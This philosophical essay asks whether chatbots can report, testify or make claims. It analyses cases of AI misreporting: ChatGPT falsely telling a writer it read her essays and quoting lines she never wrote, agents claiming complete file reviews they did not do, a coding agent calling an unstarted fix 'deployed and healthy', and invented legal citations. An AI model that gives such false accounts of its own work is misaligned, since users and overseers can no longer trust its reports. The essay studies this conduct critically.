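Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose which of her essays to include in a letter to a literary agent. She posted screenshots of the conversation that June under the title "Diabolus Ex Machina", and Stone and Stojnić (2026) examine it closely in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*. ChatGPT invited her to send the essays so that it could pick the strongest. When she asked how it would know, it said it would read them as a publishing professional does and judge qualities such as style and originality. She sent a link to an essay on Medium. ChatGPT did not retrieve the text, but it called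 the essay "a stunning piece" and praised its emotional clarity and restraint.

Guinzburg sent more links, and ChatGPT gave more praise, until she became suspicious. She asked whether it was really reading the essays, since its last response had left out Madonna and Instagram. ChatGPT replied that it was reading "every word", and that her line about Madonna and her description of Instagram as "a collective adolescent breakdown" had stuck with it. Guinzburg told it that she hadn't written either line.

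ChatGPT then offered what it called a full and honest response. It said that it could usually read pieces on Medium but that Substack was more restrictive, and that it had tried and failed to open her essay "Girl before a mirror" there. It said it had not mentioned Madonna or Instagram "because I never saw them." Stone and Stojnić point out that it had not read the Medium pieces either. By the end it was describing itself as careless and dishonest.

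The praise was not a report on the essays, because nothing in them had influenced it. It may still have been true, as the sleeping man's words about the van were, since Guinzburg's writing may well be clear and restrained. ChatGPT's assurance that it was reading every word was a false statement about its own activity, and it also had no basis.

ChatGPT's confession, "I never saw them," was true, but it may not have come from checking. It came with a false account of which essays ChatGPT had read, and Guinzburg had just told ChatGPT that its quotations were invented, which is enough to explain the admission. If her complaint does explain it, the admission was as spurious as the praise, and so was ChatGPT's description of itself as dishonest.

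In *LLMs*, a post from the same month, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus denied that ChatGPT was lying, on the grounds that it has no intentions. He suggested that models able to open links would probably do better in this kind of conversation but would still make things up. Retrieval fixes part of the problem, because the text of an essay can shape the response once it is in the input. But tests with images show that a model may not use a source it has access to, and may not be able to tell when a source is missing.

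### Images and sensor readings

A model that receives a photograph of the barrier has the right kind of input for a report. The program turns the image into numbers that the network processes along with the question, and a different image can produce a different answer. But on a given occasion the answer may not depend on the image, just as an eyewitness may be standing at the bridge with her eyes shut.

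*Mirage Probes* (2026) compares M(x, q), a model's response to image x and question q, with M(∅, q), its response to the same question with no image. If the model purports to describe an image even when there is none, its answer when there is one may not depend on the image either. A single output doesn't show whether it does, so one has to remove the image and see what changes.

In the experiments of *MIRAGE* (2026), models that had received no image described one anyway, typically one that would justify the answer they chose. These descriptions showed no noticeable difference from those the models gave when they did have an image. Some of the answers were correct even though the reasoning cited visual features that did not exist, so the experiments produced true but spurious reports on a large scale.

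Training helps explain why. The relevant quantity is the conditional mutual information between the answer A and the image V, given the question Q:

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

H stands for uncertainty, so the formula measures how much the image reduces uncertainty about the answer once the question is known. If the question is what colour the banana is, the image hardly reduces it. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) proves that a model that ignores the image can come within I(A; V | Q) of the best possible training loss. When the answers can be guessed from the questions, training therefore barely penalises a model for ignoring the image. The paper also cites a finding that at least one leading model correctly answered three quarters of a set of questions without the images.

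A model can learn to detect that an image is missing. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* trained models to distinguish the correct image for a question from incorrect ones, and to decline when the image didn't support an answer. This eliminated made-up answers to blank images. Most of the remaining failures involved images of the right kind but the wrong instance, such as another patient's scan, and the models also began refusing some questions about good images. So the ability to tell whether one is observing anything seems separable from the ability to observe, and at least partly trainable.

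Sensor readings also raise the question of who made the observation. The chatbot with the traffic feed produces its sentence because this morning's entry lists the barrier as down. If the speaker is the whole product, including its tools, the entry is arguably the speaker's own record, and the chatbot reports the closure. If the speaker is the single conversation, the entry is more like a note from someone else, and the chatbot is closer to the messenger than to the eyewitness.

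### Reports of work just done

An agent, meaning a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, looks like the best candidate for a genuine reporter. When it describes what it did, the record of its actions is usually still in its input, so it can say which files it opened even if it observed the outside world incorrectly.

*MCAIR* (2026) defines such a report as unfaithful when the final message claims or strongly implies that the agent completed the task, but the record does not support this. The definition does not depend on intention, so it covers honest mistakes as well as deception.

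It also covers cases that may not be reports at all. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) studies embodied agents, which move around an environment and are supposed to issue a "report" action when they have finished. Many false reports of success came from agents that had made no progress. These agents may have misjudged the situation, or they may have used the action as a default way to exit. If they used it to exit, the action had no more to do with success than the ferry company's paid warnings have to do with the barrier. Agents also fail to report success when they achieve it. The model InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 episodes but failed to report it in 201 of them, usually because it wandered on instead.

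Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how accurately agents report what they have read. They gave twelve models five file-review tasks, such as auditing the security of a billing service or vetting a collection of mathematical proofs. Each model attempted each task twenty times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, which left 1,140 runs. All the files for a task fitted within every model's context window, and the prompts asked the agents to report the scope of their reviews. The researchers used tool records to determine which files each agent had read, leniently counting a file as read if even one line unique to it had reached the agent. A separate model then compared each agent's final account with these findings.

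| What happened | Runs | Share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|
| Agent read something from every file | 366 | – |
| Agent missed files and said so | 152 | 19.6% |
| Agent missed files and didn't mention it | 213 | 27.5% |
| Agent missed files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% |

At most 47 per cent of the claims of complete review (366 out of 775) could have been true, because only 366 agents got through every file. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. By Sellars's standard, "I reviewed all the files" failed the most basic requirement, that a report respond reliably to the fact, even though the fact was on record in the agent's own input.

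Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 per cent of them, while agents that had read from every file missed 32 per cent. Making agents delegate some of the reading to subagents increased coverage, but agents still failed to disclose the gap in 83 to 100 per cent of incomplete reviews, depending on the model.

These rates are probably higher than in everyday use. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and newer models have come out since. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked a sample of 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents against the record of what the agents had done. In 162 of them (37 per cent), at least one claim was false or went beyond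 the evidence. The error rates given for an automated detector imply that about a fifth of the individual claims were unfaithful. Most of what agents say about their work is therefore accurate, but a typical report contains several claims, so many reports include at least one that is unfaithful.

Agents usually go wrong by exaggerating, not by wholesale invention of the Guinzburg kind. In a separate set of 339 unfaithful claims that agents had admitted to when users challenged them, Yang and colleagues classed 69 per cent as overstating what the work had achieved. Only 13 per cent misdescribed a measurement, an action or the result of a check. One agent created four to-do files in a folder that already held six and reported a total of fourteen, which is a genuine report with a mistake in it. Another uploaded a fix to the project's code and announced that the live service was "deployed and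 healthy". A health check had passed, but it had tested the previous version, and the new one had not yet started. The agent had grounds for saying that it had uploaded a fix and that a health check had passed, but not that the fix was live. An eyewitness makes much the same mistake if she sees the barrier down and tells drivers that the bridge will be closed all week.

Agents usually have the information they need to tell when their reports go beyond their grounds. Yang and colleagues built their detector on GPT-6 Astra, gave it only the report and the record that preceded it, and told it what kinds of discrepancy to look for. It caught 87 per cent of the unfaithful claims, compared with 60 per cent when they simply asked the same model to find any. So a current model can often check a report against its ground when asked to. An agent that writes its report without checking differs from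 the archaeologist, who cannot say what guides her, because the agent usually has the record available and hasn't consulted it.

Smyth and colleagues suspect that training is the cause, because graders that see only a convincing summary will reward it whether or not the work was done. OpenAI gave the same explanation for false claims by its model o3, and responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled the reader, by a false claim or by silence, in 94 per cent of their incomplete reviews.

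A report that claims no more than its evidence supports can still be useful. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that tested a plugin against a stand-in for the real program, saw it start in 19 milliseconds, and told the user that it should now start normally. The plugin hung on the next attempt. They suggest that the agent should have reported the successful test, said that the test used a stand-in, and added that nobody had yet tried the plugin in the real program.

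## What testifying and relaying testimony require

To testify is to invite someone to take one's word for something. When an eyewitness tells a driver that a bridge is closed, he has to take her word for it unless he goes to look. A person therefore has to testify to somebody, although she can assert something to nobody in particular.

Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, compares two cases. In one, a woman sees that a man needs to know the time and tells him it's noon, but he doesn't think her words give him any reason to believe it. In the other, he overhears her telling someone else that it's noon and again sees no reason to believe it. She can feel slighted only in the first case, because only then did she offer him her word. Even then, he doesn't slight her if he doubts something other than her, for example because he saw her bang her watch against a lamp-post or knows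 she got the time from somebody he distrusts.

On Hinchman's analysis, a speaker sincerely tells a hearer that p if and only if the hearer recognises that, in asserting p, she intends him to gain a reason to believe p through this recognition. Telling therefore requires uptake but not belief. If he understands her but refuses to believe her, she has still told him, although she wanted him to believe her.

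Telling someone something also gives him a claim on the speaker. Suppose the driver turns round and his passenger asks how he knows that the bridge is closed. He can refer the passenger to the eyewitness who told him, and if the eyewitness had no grounds, he can complain that she misled him. A cyclist who overheard the eyewitness can criticise her for speaking without grounds, but he can't make the driver's complaint, because she wasn't talking to him.

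### The assurance view

Hinchman and Richard Moran both defend the assurance view of testimony, on which the hearer's reason to believe comes from the speaker's taking responsibility for the truth of what she says. Moran set out his version in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) and later in a book, *The Exchange of Words*. Peter Graham, reviewing the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews in 2020, illustrates the contrast with ordinary evidence. If your friend gets up from the couch and heads to the fridge for another beer, you have evidence that there is beer in the fridge, but he hasn't vouched for it as he would by telling you.

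It isn't obvious why taking responsibility should make a speaker's words worth believing. Graham answers on Moran's behalf that she would hardly give her hearer a right to complain unless she had good grounds to offer him. If that is right, the cyclist has as much reason to believe her as the driver does. Similarly, everyone on the road can rely on a speed limit being enforced, even though only the police can enforce it. Moran accepts this consequence, whereas Hinchman thinks only the addressee gets the distinctive reason.

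Graham's answer makes it hard for a chatbot to give assurances. A chatbot can add "I'm certain" to any sentence, but if it loses nothing when the driver complains, those words are no sign that it has grounds. The company behind it may have something to lose. If so, that risk gives the driver a reason to believe the chatbot, but the company has assured him rather than the chatbot.

Moran also argues that a speaker's words can't simply be evidence of what she believes, because evidence loses its value once we learn that someone planted it to influence us. Graham replies that this depends on why they planted it. A footprint left to frame an innocent man is worthless, but the marks a hiker cuts into trees for her friends are good evidence because she meant them to be found.

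A more serious problem for the assurance view is that a small child can tell her father where her toys are without taking any responsibility for his beliefs. Graham concludes that assuring is one way of telling people things, and that Moran has not shown it to be the basic one. This seems right, and it means that a chatbot that can't assure anyone of anything might still tell people things in some weaker sense.

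### A teacher who doesn't believe her lesson

Jennifer Lackey holds that testimony gives people knowledge because the statement is reliable, whatever the speaker believes. Her best-known example is Stella, a schoolteacher and devout creationist. Stella rejects evolution on faith, but she recognises that the scientific evidence supports it and thinks she has a duty to teach what the evidence supports. She consults good sources, prepares careful notes and tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. They believe her, and Lackey argues that they come to know it from her, even though Stella doesn't know it herself because she doesn't believe it.

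Defenders of the assurance view can accept much of this. Moran distinguishes two kinds of sincerity, believing what you say and having the justification you present yourself as having. He thinks the hearer's reason to believe depends on the justification. A lawyer may have an excellent argument for something she doesn't believe, and Stella is in much the same position.

Hinchman (2013), in *Assertion, Sincerity, and Knowledge*, describes a more everyday case. Sheila, who is allergic to nuts, has split a muffin with Aaron, who merely dislikes their taste. Aaron asks whether it contains nuts. Sheila thinks this very unlikely and, with the subway doors about to close, says that it doesn't. She would not draw that conclusion for herself, since a mistake could put her in hospital. Hinchman thinks she answers properly, because declining to answer would suggest that the question was still open for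 someone with as little at stake as Aaron.

So a speaker can testify that p without believing p, but it doesn't follow that something with no beliefs at all could testify. Stella believes that the evidence favours evolution and that her sources are sound, and these beliefs make her lesson reliable. Sheila also has beliefs about the muffin and about what Aaron needs.

On Lackey's account, however, the beliefs matter only because they make the statement reliable, and something else could make it reliable instead. If the chatbot with the live traffic feed follows the feed dependably, a driver could learn about the closure from it. But he could also learn about it from the sensor display, so his gaining this knowledge doesn't show that anything has testified to him.

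Lackey's definition of testifying, which Freiman (2024) quotes in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, seems at first to include the chatbot. A speaker testifies that p if she reasonably intends her communication to convey that p, or if others reasonably take it to convey that p. The second condition covers cases like Sylvia Plath's diaries, which inform readers although Plath wasn't writing for them. Drivers reasonably take the chatbot's reply to convey that the bridge is closed, so the chatbot meets the definition. Yet Lackey also says that testimony comes only from persons, because only they have intentions, desires and motives. This restriction fits awkwardly with a definition under which a speaker can testify without intending to inform anyone. Lackey could say that Plath had a mind and meant something by her words, even if she didn't mean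 to tell us anything.

Goldberg (2010), in *Assertion, Testimony, and the Epistemic Significance of Speech*, distinguishes producing testimony from testifying. He imagines a speaker with such high standards that her speculations are more reliable than most people's assertions. A hearer who knows her record believes something because she speculated that it was so. Goldberg counts her speculation as testimony, at least for this hearer, but says she hasn't testified, because she wasn't trying to offer testimony. A reliable chatbot could similarly produce testimony for people who know its record without testifying. Goldberg adds that when a speaker does less than assert, the hearer has to do more to decide whether to believe her.

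### How a hearer might judge a chatbot

Magnus (2025) argues in *On trusting chatbots* that chatbots are unusually hard to judge as sources because the methods people ordinarily use don't work on them.

| What people go by | Why it fails with a chatbot, according to Magnus |
|---|---|
| The source's authority | A chatbot has no concern for truth, and it has a model only of what people write, not of the world |
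| An expert-sounding style | People usually pick up the style while learning the subject, but a chatbot can produce the style without the knowledge |
| Plausible content | Hearers can reject absurd answers but can't rely on plausible ones, because a chatbot doesn't distinguish guesses from assertions |
| Correct answers on what the hearer already knows | A chatbot's reliability on one topic says little about its reliability on the next |
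| Agreement with other sources | Other chatbots add little, and someone who checks traditional sources didn't need the chatbot |

Magnus tried the fourth method on ChatGPT. It explained the argument from inductive risk, a well-known topic in the philosophy of science, fairly well. When he asked about the closely related James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a label that only a handful of papers use, its answers were often terrible. One answer listed William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis as the people the thesis was named after. A reader who already knew about inductive risk and trusted ChatGPT because it explained that topic well would have been misled when he asked about the thesis he didn't know.

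The model was GPT-3.5, which is long out of date, and researchers have to measure for each system how well accuracy on one topic predicts accuracy on the next. Magnus replies that developers keep changing their systems, so a track record may describe a model that no longer exists. His argument about authority is weaker. He says he believes an online shop when its website lists a product as out of stock, although the website has no more concern for truth than a chatbot has. He can trust it because he has a rough idea of why the listing would match what is in the warehouse. A chatbot user therefore needs some way of telling where a particular answer came from. If the chatbot names its source correctly, the user can again use all five methods, by applying them to the source.

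### Passing on someone else's word

The messenger at the bridge, who tells drivers what the keeper told her, doesn't have to believe him or fully understand him. She can relay that he says the bridge is closed even if she thinks he has been drinking, and a courier can carry a chemist's instructions to a factory without knowing what half the words mean. But she must keep track of who made the claim. If the keeper said the bridge was closed and he was wrong, the mistake is his, but if he never said it, the messenger has misled the drivers about what he said, even if the bridge happens to be closed.

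Relaying testimony takes more than transmitting words. When Freiman's smartphone reads out a text from his brother, the testimony is his brother's and the phone only transmits it. The messenger chooses what to pass on and how to word it, so she can misrepresent the keeper in ways that a phone can't. A chatbot also makes these choices when it summarises a document.

The LessWrong essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025) gives a good example of why it matters to keep track of where testimony originates. David concludes that people should ostracise Alice because Carol says she is a liar and Bob says she is a cheat, but Carol and Bob are both relying on Eve. Suppose, using invented numbers, that David starts out thinking there is an even chance that Alice is dishonest, and that an accusation is four times as likely if she is dishonest as if she is honest. Two independent accusations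 would raise the odds that she is dishonest to 16 to 1, or about 94 per cent. If both come from Eve, they count as only one accusation, and the odds are 4 to 1, or 80 per cent.

A chatbot that summarises a source it cites can come close to relaying. Suppose a driver asks about a bridge, and the chatbot, which has the highways agency's notice in its input, answers, "The agency says the bridge is closed until Friday," and links to the notice. As with a report, the answer has to depend on the notice. If it does, the driver knows whom to believe or disbelieve, and he can follow the link to check. The chatbot needs no belief about the bridge, so relaying is easier for a machine than testifying in its own name. Magnus objects that a chatbot treats all text alike, and that only differences in its internal weights separate the passage it is quoting from everything else it might say. This is a good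 objection when the chatbot quotes from training alone, but when the notice is in the input, an ordinary program can compare the quotation with it word for word.

When a chatbot answers from training alone that the bridge usually closes for repairs in winter, it may be drawing on hundreds of texts without naming any. This isn't relaying, since the driver cannot tell whose word he would be taking. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, also denies that it is the joint testimony of everyone who wrote those texts, because the writers did not intend to testify together, and because treating the system itself as a collective knower makes it too much like a person. The LessWrong essay compares the effect to pollution, because unsourced claims pass for a consensus that may not exist. A neighbour who says "I've heard it closes in winter" at least tells the driver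 that this is hearsay.

A chatbot can also attribute words to a source that never said them. In 2023 two American lawyers submitted a legal filing that cited and quoted judicial opinions ChatGPT had invented. When one of them asked whether the cases were real, ChatGPT answered, according to Magnus, that it had double-checked and found them in legal databases, which it could not consult. ChatGPT was not relaying anything, because the opinions did not exist. The judge fined the lawyers, who had submitted the citations in their own names.

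Made-up sources are the extreme case. An assistant may also link to a real article that doesn't support its answer, or present a newspaper's opinion as fact. In 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists assess AI assistants' answers to questions about the news, and poor sourcing was the most common serious problem.

### Whether testimony needs a mind behind it

*LLM-generated text is not testimony* makes a broader case against machine testimony. It argues that readers care about the thinking behind a text as well as the words. They want to ask the writer what she meant, see her change her mind, and remember how often she has been right. The writer also stakes some of her reputation on what she publishes. According to the essay, language models as of 2025 have no such thinking behind their text, so a sentence from one is "said by no one, to no one, for no reason". The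 essay concludes that people should not share such text as though somebody had written it.

Some of the support for this is out of date. According to the essay, no mind is carrying out investigations behind the text, and the text's producer won't correct itself or run experiments. But the coding agents in the work-report studies run tests and revise their work based on the results, even if they then describe that work badly. One can still deny that they have minds, but not on the grounds that they never investigate anything.

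The advice about sharing text doesn't depend on whether models have minds. One commenter on the essay points out that even if they do, what they write isn't *your* testimony. The same is true of text by a human ghostwriter. Someone who posts a chatbot's paragraph under her own name misleads readers about whose word they are taking. The commenter's point doesn't settle whether a paragraph openly attributed to a chatbot could be testimony.

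How much the writer's mind matters also depends on the text. An account of surviving a flood is worth little if nobody lived through what it describes. The value of a calculation of tomorrow's tides depends on its arithmetic, which a reader can check. Testimony matters most when the reader can't check, so the essay's argument is strongest for text that people have to take on trust.

### Respect between speakers

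In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Mahrad Almotahari argues in six steps that language models can't give their word because they can't respect the people they talk to.

1. To be a cooperative speaker, one must have discursive respect.
2. Present-day language models are incapable of discursive respect.
3. So they are incapable of cooperative speech.
4. To assert something, one must be able to transmit knowledge in the way that fully successful assertions do.
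5. To transmit knowledge in that way, one must be able to be a cooperative speaker.
6. So present-day language models can't assert anything.

Almotahari uses "assertion" to mean speech in which someone gives her word as part of a joint inquiry. His conclusion is therefore about testifying, and a model could still present things as true in some less demanding sense.

Discursive respect is a disposition to give proper weight to what your conversational partner is trying to achieve, and to speak accordingly. The first premise comes from Paul Grice's theory of conversation, in which cooperative speakers try to be informative, truthful, relevant and clear for the sake of a shared purpose. Stella has discursive respect for her pupils, so her case doesn't undermine the argument.

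Almotahari supports the second premise indirectly, arguing that in a joint activity that depends on cooperation, anyone who receives respect owes it in return, and failing to return it is free riding. I owe you an explanation or an apology if I walk away while you are in the middle of a sentence, but I owe a chatbot nothing if I close the tab while it is still answering. So the chatbot can't have been showing me respect. Almotahari suggests that I owe it nothing because it can't be made to feel small, and only something that can be hurt in that way is owed this kind of consideration.

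The fourth and fifth premises rest on what happens when all goes well. A hearer who finds out that a speaker didn't care about getting things right for him loses the justification that her word gave him. He may still learn from her if he has separate evidence that she is reliable, but Almotahari thinks he is then treating her words as a signal, like a monkey's alarm call. Almotahari gives the same answer to those who say that an accurate enough chatbot must be asserting things.

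The inference from closing the tab is doubtful. Proper consideration for someone's goals depends on what the goals are. If a chatbot's only goal in the conversation is to help me, and I already have the answer I needed, I can close the tab and still take full account of its goal. I would then owe it no apology, even if it had discursive respect for me. The appeal to hurt feelings is doubtful too. A librarian who couldn't be upset by rudeness might still take great care over her readers' questions, and readers who exploited her would be treating her unfairly. So the capacity to be hurt in that way doesn't seem necessary for giving or deserving respect.

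The fourth premise also implies that small children don't assert anything, since they often can't cooperate in Grice's sense. Almotahari accepts this and says that they transmit knowledge in a different way. But then a chatbot that fails to assert in this sense is in the same category as the toddler who says "Bridge closed!", and many people would say that she has told them something. The argument gives a reason to deny that chatbots are full partners in a conversation, but it doesn't show that nobody can learn from being told things by one.

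### Informants and mere sources

Some philosophers, such as Petruzella (2025) in *The Inconsistency Critique*, think that people already treat chatbots as more than instruments. Petruzella starts from a distinction that Miranda Fricker took from Edward Craig. A mere source, such as a thermometer, gives information without taking part in a conversation. An informant is a speaker whom people can challenge, and whose honesty they can question as well as their accuracy. Petruzella observes that people argue with chatbots, accept their corrections, rely on what they say and get frustrated when they are evasive.

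Petruzella argues that this treatment carries commitments, and that people drop them when a chatbot talks about its inner states. A user who accepts its word about the Battle of Hastings dismisses its remark that a problem is interesting. He thinks users dismiss such remarks because of the topic, not anything about the particular statement, and that this is the topic on which believing the chatbot would bring moral obligations. People do take a chatbot seriously when it says it is uncertain, which he regards as further evidence that they choose which of its statements to accept based on what suits them.

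A more charitable explanation is that a chatbot's statements about the world are easier to check than its statements about itself. Anyone can look up the date of a battle, and researchers can compare a chatbot's stated confidence with how often it is right. Nobody has a comparable check on whether it finds a problem interesting, and training may have taught it to say so whether or not it does. People trust human informants selectively too, believing a plumber about pipes but not about the stock market. Petruzella accepts that the two kinds of statement differ but thinks the difference is less decisive than it looks. His argument does give a reason to at least consider what a chatbot says about itself.

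The argument also does not show that chatbots are informants. Petruzella says explicitly that it concerns how people treat chatbots' outputs, not what the outputs are, and someone could make his practice consistent by treating chatbots as mere sources on every subject. Petruzella asks why anyone who thinks the exchange is only a pretence would carry on with it. An obvious reason is that telling a chatbot "That's not right" often produces a better answer, much as rewording a search produces better results. A user can do this without having a view on whether he is correcting a speaker.

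Freiman tries to avoid the choice between informants and instruments. He argues that theories of instruments deal with readings and signals and neglect language, while theories of testimony assume a speaker who has intentions, can be held responsible and can be trusted rather than merely relied on. He therefore proposes a separate category of technology-based beliefs, which people acquire from sentences that a non-human source produces. His later paper gives three conditions for what he calls AI-testimony. The output must convey a proposition, an AI system must generate and deliver it without direct human involvement, and receiving it must feel similar to receiving testimony from a person. Both chatbots meet these conditions, but the recorded announcement at the bridge does not, because an official composed it.

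AI-testimony is a convenient category, but it doesn't tell a driver when to believe what he reads. Under Freiman's definition, a person obtains knowledge by AI-testimony if the three conditions hold and the proposition is true. The chatbot without the traffic feed could meet all of these requirements by guessing correctly that the bridge is closed today, but a lucky guess doesn't give anyone knowledge. The definition needs to require reliability, as Lackey's account does. The similarity condition doesn't ensure reliability, since a chatbot's answer isn't more likely to be true because it appears on the screen as if someone were typing it.

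Accounts of testimony differ on whether people can make a chatbot a testifier by treating it as one. Some things do acquire a status this way, as pieces of paper become money when enough people accept them. On Lackey's definition, without her restriction to persons, an output is testimony if hearers reasonably take it to convey, for example, that the bridge is closed. On the assurance view, such treatment is not enough, because the speaker must have taken responsibility for what she said. A chatbot's readiness to apologise doesn't show that it ever took responsibility.

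## What claiming requires, and who can be held to a claim

A speaker who claims something in the narrow sense undertakes to defend it or take it back if someone challenges it. English has no word reserved for this. People say that an anonymous letter "claims" the mayor takes bribes, and journalists often write "claims" when they doubt what someone has said. These looser uses are correct English, but they don't make the distinction that the narrow sense does.

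Distinguishing between presenting something as true and being answerable for it is useful because a speaker can do the first without the second. A toddler who says "Bridge closed!" presents the bridge as closed, but a driver who turns round because of her can't reasonably demand her reasons. Someone who pins an unsigned note to the barrier saying that the bridge is unsafe wants people to believe it, but has made sure that nobody can ask how they know. An engineer who signs an inspection report can be asked to justify what it says. If one word covers all three cases, the question of whether chatbots make claims has no clear answer.

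The undertaking doesn't have to be sincere. An engineer who has already decided to ignore every letter about her report has still made a claim, because other people now have the right to demand an answer from her.

### Keeping score

Robert Brandom's theory of assertion, set out in a 1983 paper and then in *Making It Explicit* (1994), describes this kind of answerability in most detail. In his view, people in a conversation keep score for one another, tracking what each speaker is committed to and which of those commitments she is entitled to. The score changes with each move in the conversation.

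- A speaker who is committed to a proposition is also committed to what follows from it, whether or not she has noticed. If the only bus to the island uses the bridge, someone who says that the bridge is closed is committed to the bus not getting through.
- Two propositions are incompatible if being committed to one rules out being entitled to the other. A speaker can be committed to both, but she can't be entitled to both.
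- A speaker often has entitlement by default. Once somebody challenges her, she has to give a reason, or refer the challenger to the person she heard it from.
- Hearers may repeat what she said and pass any challenges back to her.

Suppose the eyewitness tells a driver that the bridge is closed, and he has his doubts.

| Move | Commitments | Entitlements |
|---|---|---|
| The eyewitness says that the bridge is closed | She is committed to this, and so to the driver's being unable to cross | She is entitled by default |
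| The driver objects that it must be open, because a van has just come off it | He is committed to the van's having crossed and to the bridge's being open. Her commitment stands | Her entitlement is in doubt until she answers |
| She replies that she saw the barrier come down behind the van | She is now also committed to this | What she saw restores her entitlement. He remains entitled to say that the van crossed, but not that the bridge is open |
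| The driver accepts this, phones a friend and says that the bridge is closed | He drops his claim that it is open and takes on her commitment | He borrows her entitlement, and can refer his friend to her |
| The bridge keeper explains that he was only testing the barrier, and she takes back what she said | She is no longer committed to the bridge's being closed, but she is still committed to the barrier's having come down | The driver loses the entitlement he borrowed, and ought to phone his friend again |

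Taking the claim back changes her commitments from then on, but it doesn't erase the fact that she made it. If the driver had already set off on a twenty-mile detour, he could still complain.

Suppose the chatbot with the live traffic feed says her first line instead, and the feed's latest entry lists the barrier as down. The driver objects that a van has just come off the bridge, and the chatbot concedes that he is right and the bridge is open. The score looks the same as when a person withdraws a claim. The withdrawal was a mistake, because the entry could be correct even though the van had crossed, but people make such mistakes too. It would be more worrying if the chatbot would have conceded no matter what the driver said. He could then learn nothing from its concessions about whether his objections were any good, just as ChatGPT's confession to Guinzburg may only have echoed her complaint.

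Suppose the chatbot then recommends the ferry "because the bridge is closed". A person who did this would be committed to two incompatible propositions and would have to give one up. The contradiction doesn't show that the chatbot never committed itself to anything, because a speaker breaks the rule against contradicting herself only if she is still answerable for what she said before. A parrot that says "open" and then "closed" doesn't have to explain itself to anyone. The chatbot's contradiction is evidence that it tracks commitments badly, as many people do.

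Finally, the driver opens a new conversation the next day to complain about the detour, and the chatbot has no record of having mentioned a bridge. Forgetting doesn't release a person from a claim. If the engineer has forgotten her report, people can show her the signature, and she then has to defend the report or withdraw it. The driver can likewise paste in yesterday's transcript. But the engineer is still the person who signed the report, whereas it is unclear whether the new conversation is the same speaker as the old one. If the speaker is the product, it can answer today for what it said yesterday. If the speaker is a single conversation, the driver is complaining to a different speaker and should have reopened the old conversation. So the lack of an agreed speaker is a greater obstacle to commitment than the lack of memory.

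*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) holds that only the person keeps score in such exchanges. The chatbot's sentences cause him to attribute commitments and assess entitlements, but the model does neither. The exchange still has real consequences for him. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) points out that when a text sounds more certain than its grounds allow, readers feel free to use it as a premise. The driver does this when he phones his friend. If the chatbot had no grounds, both men are relying on an entitlement that never existed, and it's not clear whom they can refer a challenger to.

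### What commitment amounts to for Marsili

On Marsili's definition, a speaker who asserts p presents it as true and becomes committed to it, so people may blame her if p is false and challenge her to show that it is true. The expression she utters must have p as its content, so she does not assert anything she merely implies.

People may blame a speaker for a false assertion or stop relying on her, but these penalties are informal, and nobody is obliged to impose them. Marsili distinguishes such penalties from the duty to answer challenges, because the threat of losing her reputation gives a speaker a motive to answer but not a duty to do so.

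Marsili also disagrees with Brandom about what a challenge is. He reads Brandom as saying that a challenge must be an assertion incompatible with what the speaker said, like the driver's objection. Marsili thinks this is too narrow, because "How do you know?" also calls for a defence. He uses such questions to distinguish assertions from guesses. "What makes you think that?" is a fair response to either, but someone who was only guessing can dismiss "Is that true?" by saying she doesn't know.

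A challenge can be out of place even when the speaker is committed to what they said. If someone says "I am uttering a sentence", asking whether that is true would be silly, because everyone can hear that it is. Marsili calls such a challenge redundant. A challenge to a command such as "Eat the damn cake!" is illegitimate, because the speaker never had a proposition to defend. Only illegitimate challenges show that the speaker has no such commitment.

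Users often ask chatbots "Are you sure?" and "Where did you get that?" and expect an answer. They plainly don't regard these questions as illegitimate, as a challenge to a command would be. This suggests that people hold chatbots to the duty to answer, or at least talk as if they do. Accountability is harder to find. A driver can stop relying on a chatbot just as he can stop relying on a broken clock, and neither has to be a penalty.

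### Following a norm or fitting a pattern

Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, argues that a speaker has to follow the norms of assertion, and that chatbots' output only conforms to them, even though chatbots give reasons for what they say and often retract it when corrected. A retired man who leaves his house at eight every morning conforms to the rule "Leave by eight". His neighbour, whose employer requires it, follows the rule, and so is the only one who is late if both leave at nine one day.

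Brandom rejected the view, which he called regularism, that following a norm is just behaving regularly. One problem is that it cannot account for mistakes. If the pattern of what someone does is the norm, then whatever she does next is part of the pattern. Another problem is that any finite stretch of behaviour fits many patterns. Suppose a chatbot has taken back a hundred false statements after users objected. It may have been withdrawing what was false, or withdrawing whatever users objected to. The record fits both patterns, which lead to different behaviour only when a user objects to something true.

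Brandom held that norms exist in what people do when they treat one another's moves as correct or incorrect, usually without stating any rule. He rejected the view that following a norm means consulting an explicit rule, because a rule has to be applied, and if applying it correctly took another rule, there would be no end to it. Wittgenstein had made this point in the *Philosophical Investigations*.

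According to Sambrotta, fine-tuning doesn't bring a model into this practice, because the model learns only statistical norms about which words go together. This is a fair description of pretraining, but not of post-training, in which graders may reward a response that the base model would rarely have produced. Calling the result "statistical" commits what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, because it doesn't tell us which patterns the trained network has learned.

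Sambrotta's point about the teachers is better. An adult who corrects a child treats her as answerable for something she has committed herself to, whereas an engineer who changes a model's weights is adjusting a device. Even this contrast is less clear when children are very young, since parents say "That's not a dinosaur, that's a rhinoceros" to children who are too young to answer for anything. But parents expect their children to become answerable, and they gradually start treating them that way.

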